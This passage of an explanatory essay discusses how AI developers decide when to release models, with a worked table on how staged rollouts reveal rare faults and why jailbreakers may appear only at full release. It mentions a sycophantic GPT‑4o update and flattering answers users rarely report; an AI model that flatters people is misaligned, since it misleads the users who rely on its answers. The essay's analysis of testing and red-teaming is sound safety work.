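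Finally, a company can hear a warning and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did when testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. Launch dates make this more likely, because the company knows what it would lose by waiting, while the concern may be vague. But companies do sometimes wait. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. A working exploit or other clear finding probably makes such a delay easier to defend than a tester's feeling that something is off.

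### Releasing a model in stages

The best argument for gradual release is that public use provides far more data than any test. OpenAI follows an approach it calls iterative deployment, starting with strict safeguards and loosening them as it learns from real use. It continued testing GPT‑5.6 during a preview period before the general release. With Astra, the company first opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later.

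Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10 million conversations and the model will eventually handle 100 million a day. The developer gives it to 1 percent of users for a week, then to 10 percent for another week:

| Stage | Conversations in a week | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of users | 7 million | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10 percent of users | 70 million | 7 | 99.9% |
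| Everyone | 700 million | 70 | Almost certain |

The developer would very probably have a chance to discover the fault in the second week, after about eight failures in total, compared with 70 in one week of full release. For a failure that does little harm to the people affected, such as a rude answer or broken code, accepting those eight failures is much better than running the tens of millions of tests needed to find the fault in advance.

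A staged release reveals a fault only if someone notices the failures. If staff detect only one failure in ten, the 10 percent stage has an even chance of revealing the fault. Users are unlikely to report a flattering answer, and a week is too short to reveal harm that builds up over months.

Delaying a release can also make people less safe. OpenAI argues that GPT‑5.6 is better at finding and repairing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access helps defenders prepare. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the most capable models, even if they eventually fail, can delay misuse long enough for society to strengthen its defenses. Both arguments support early access for defenders more clearly than early access for everyone.

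Gradual release is much harder to justify when a single failure could be grave. In the example, the first stage has a 50 percent chance of producing the failure, and the developer would learn about it only when it happened. Making the stage smaller lowers that chance, but the developer also learns less from it.

Jailbreaks add another difficulty, because early users may not resemble later attackers. Vetted customers mostly want the product to work, and few will spend seven hours trying to break it. A developer could therefore see no misuse for weeks and then face its first determined attackers on the day it opens the model to everyone. Paying experts to look for jailbreaks during the limited stage would help, because the developer can still restrict access easily then.
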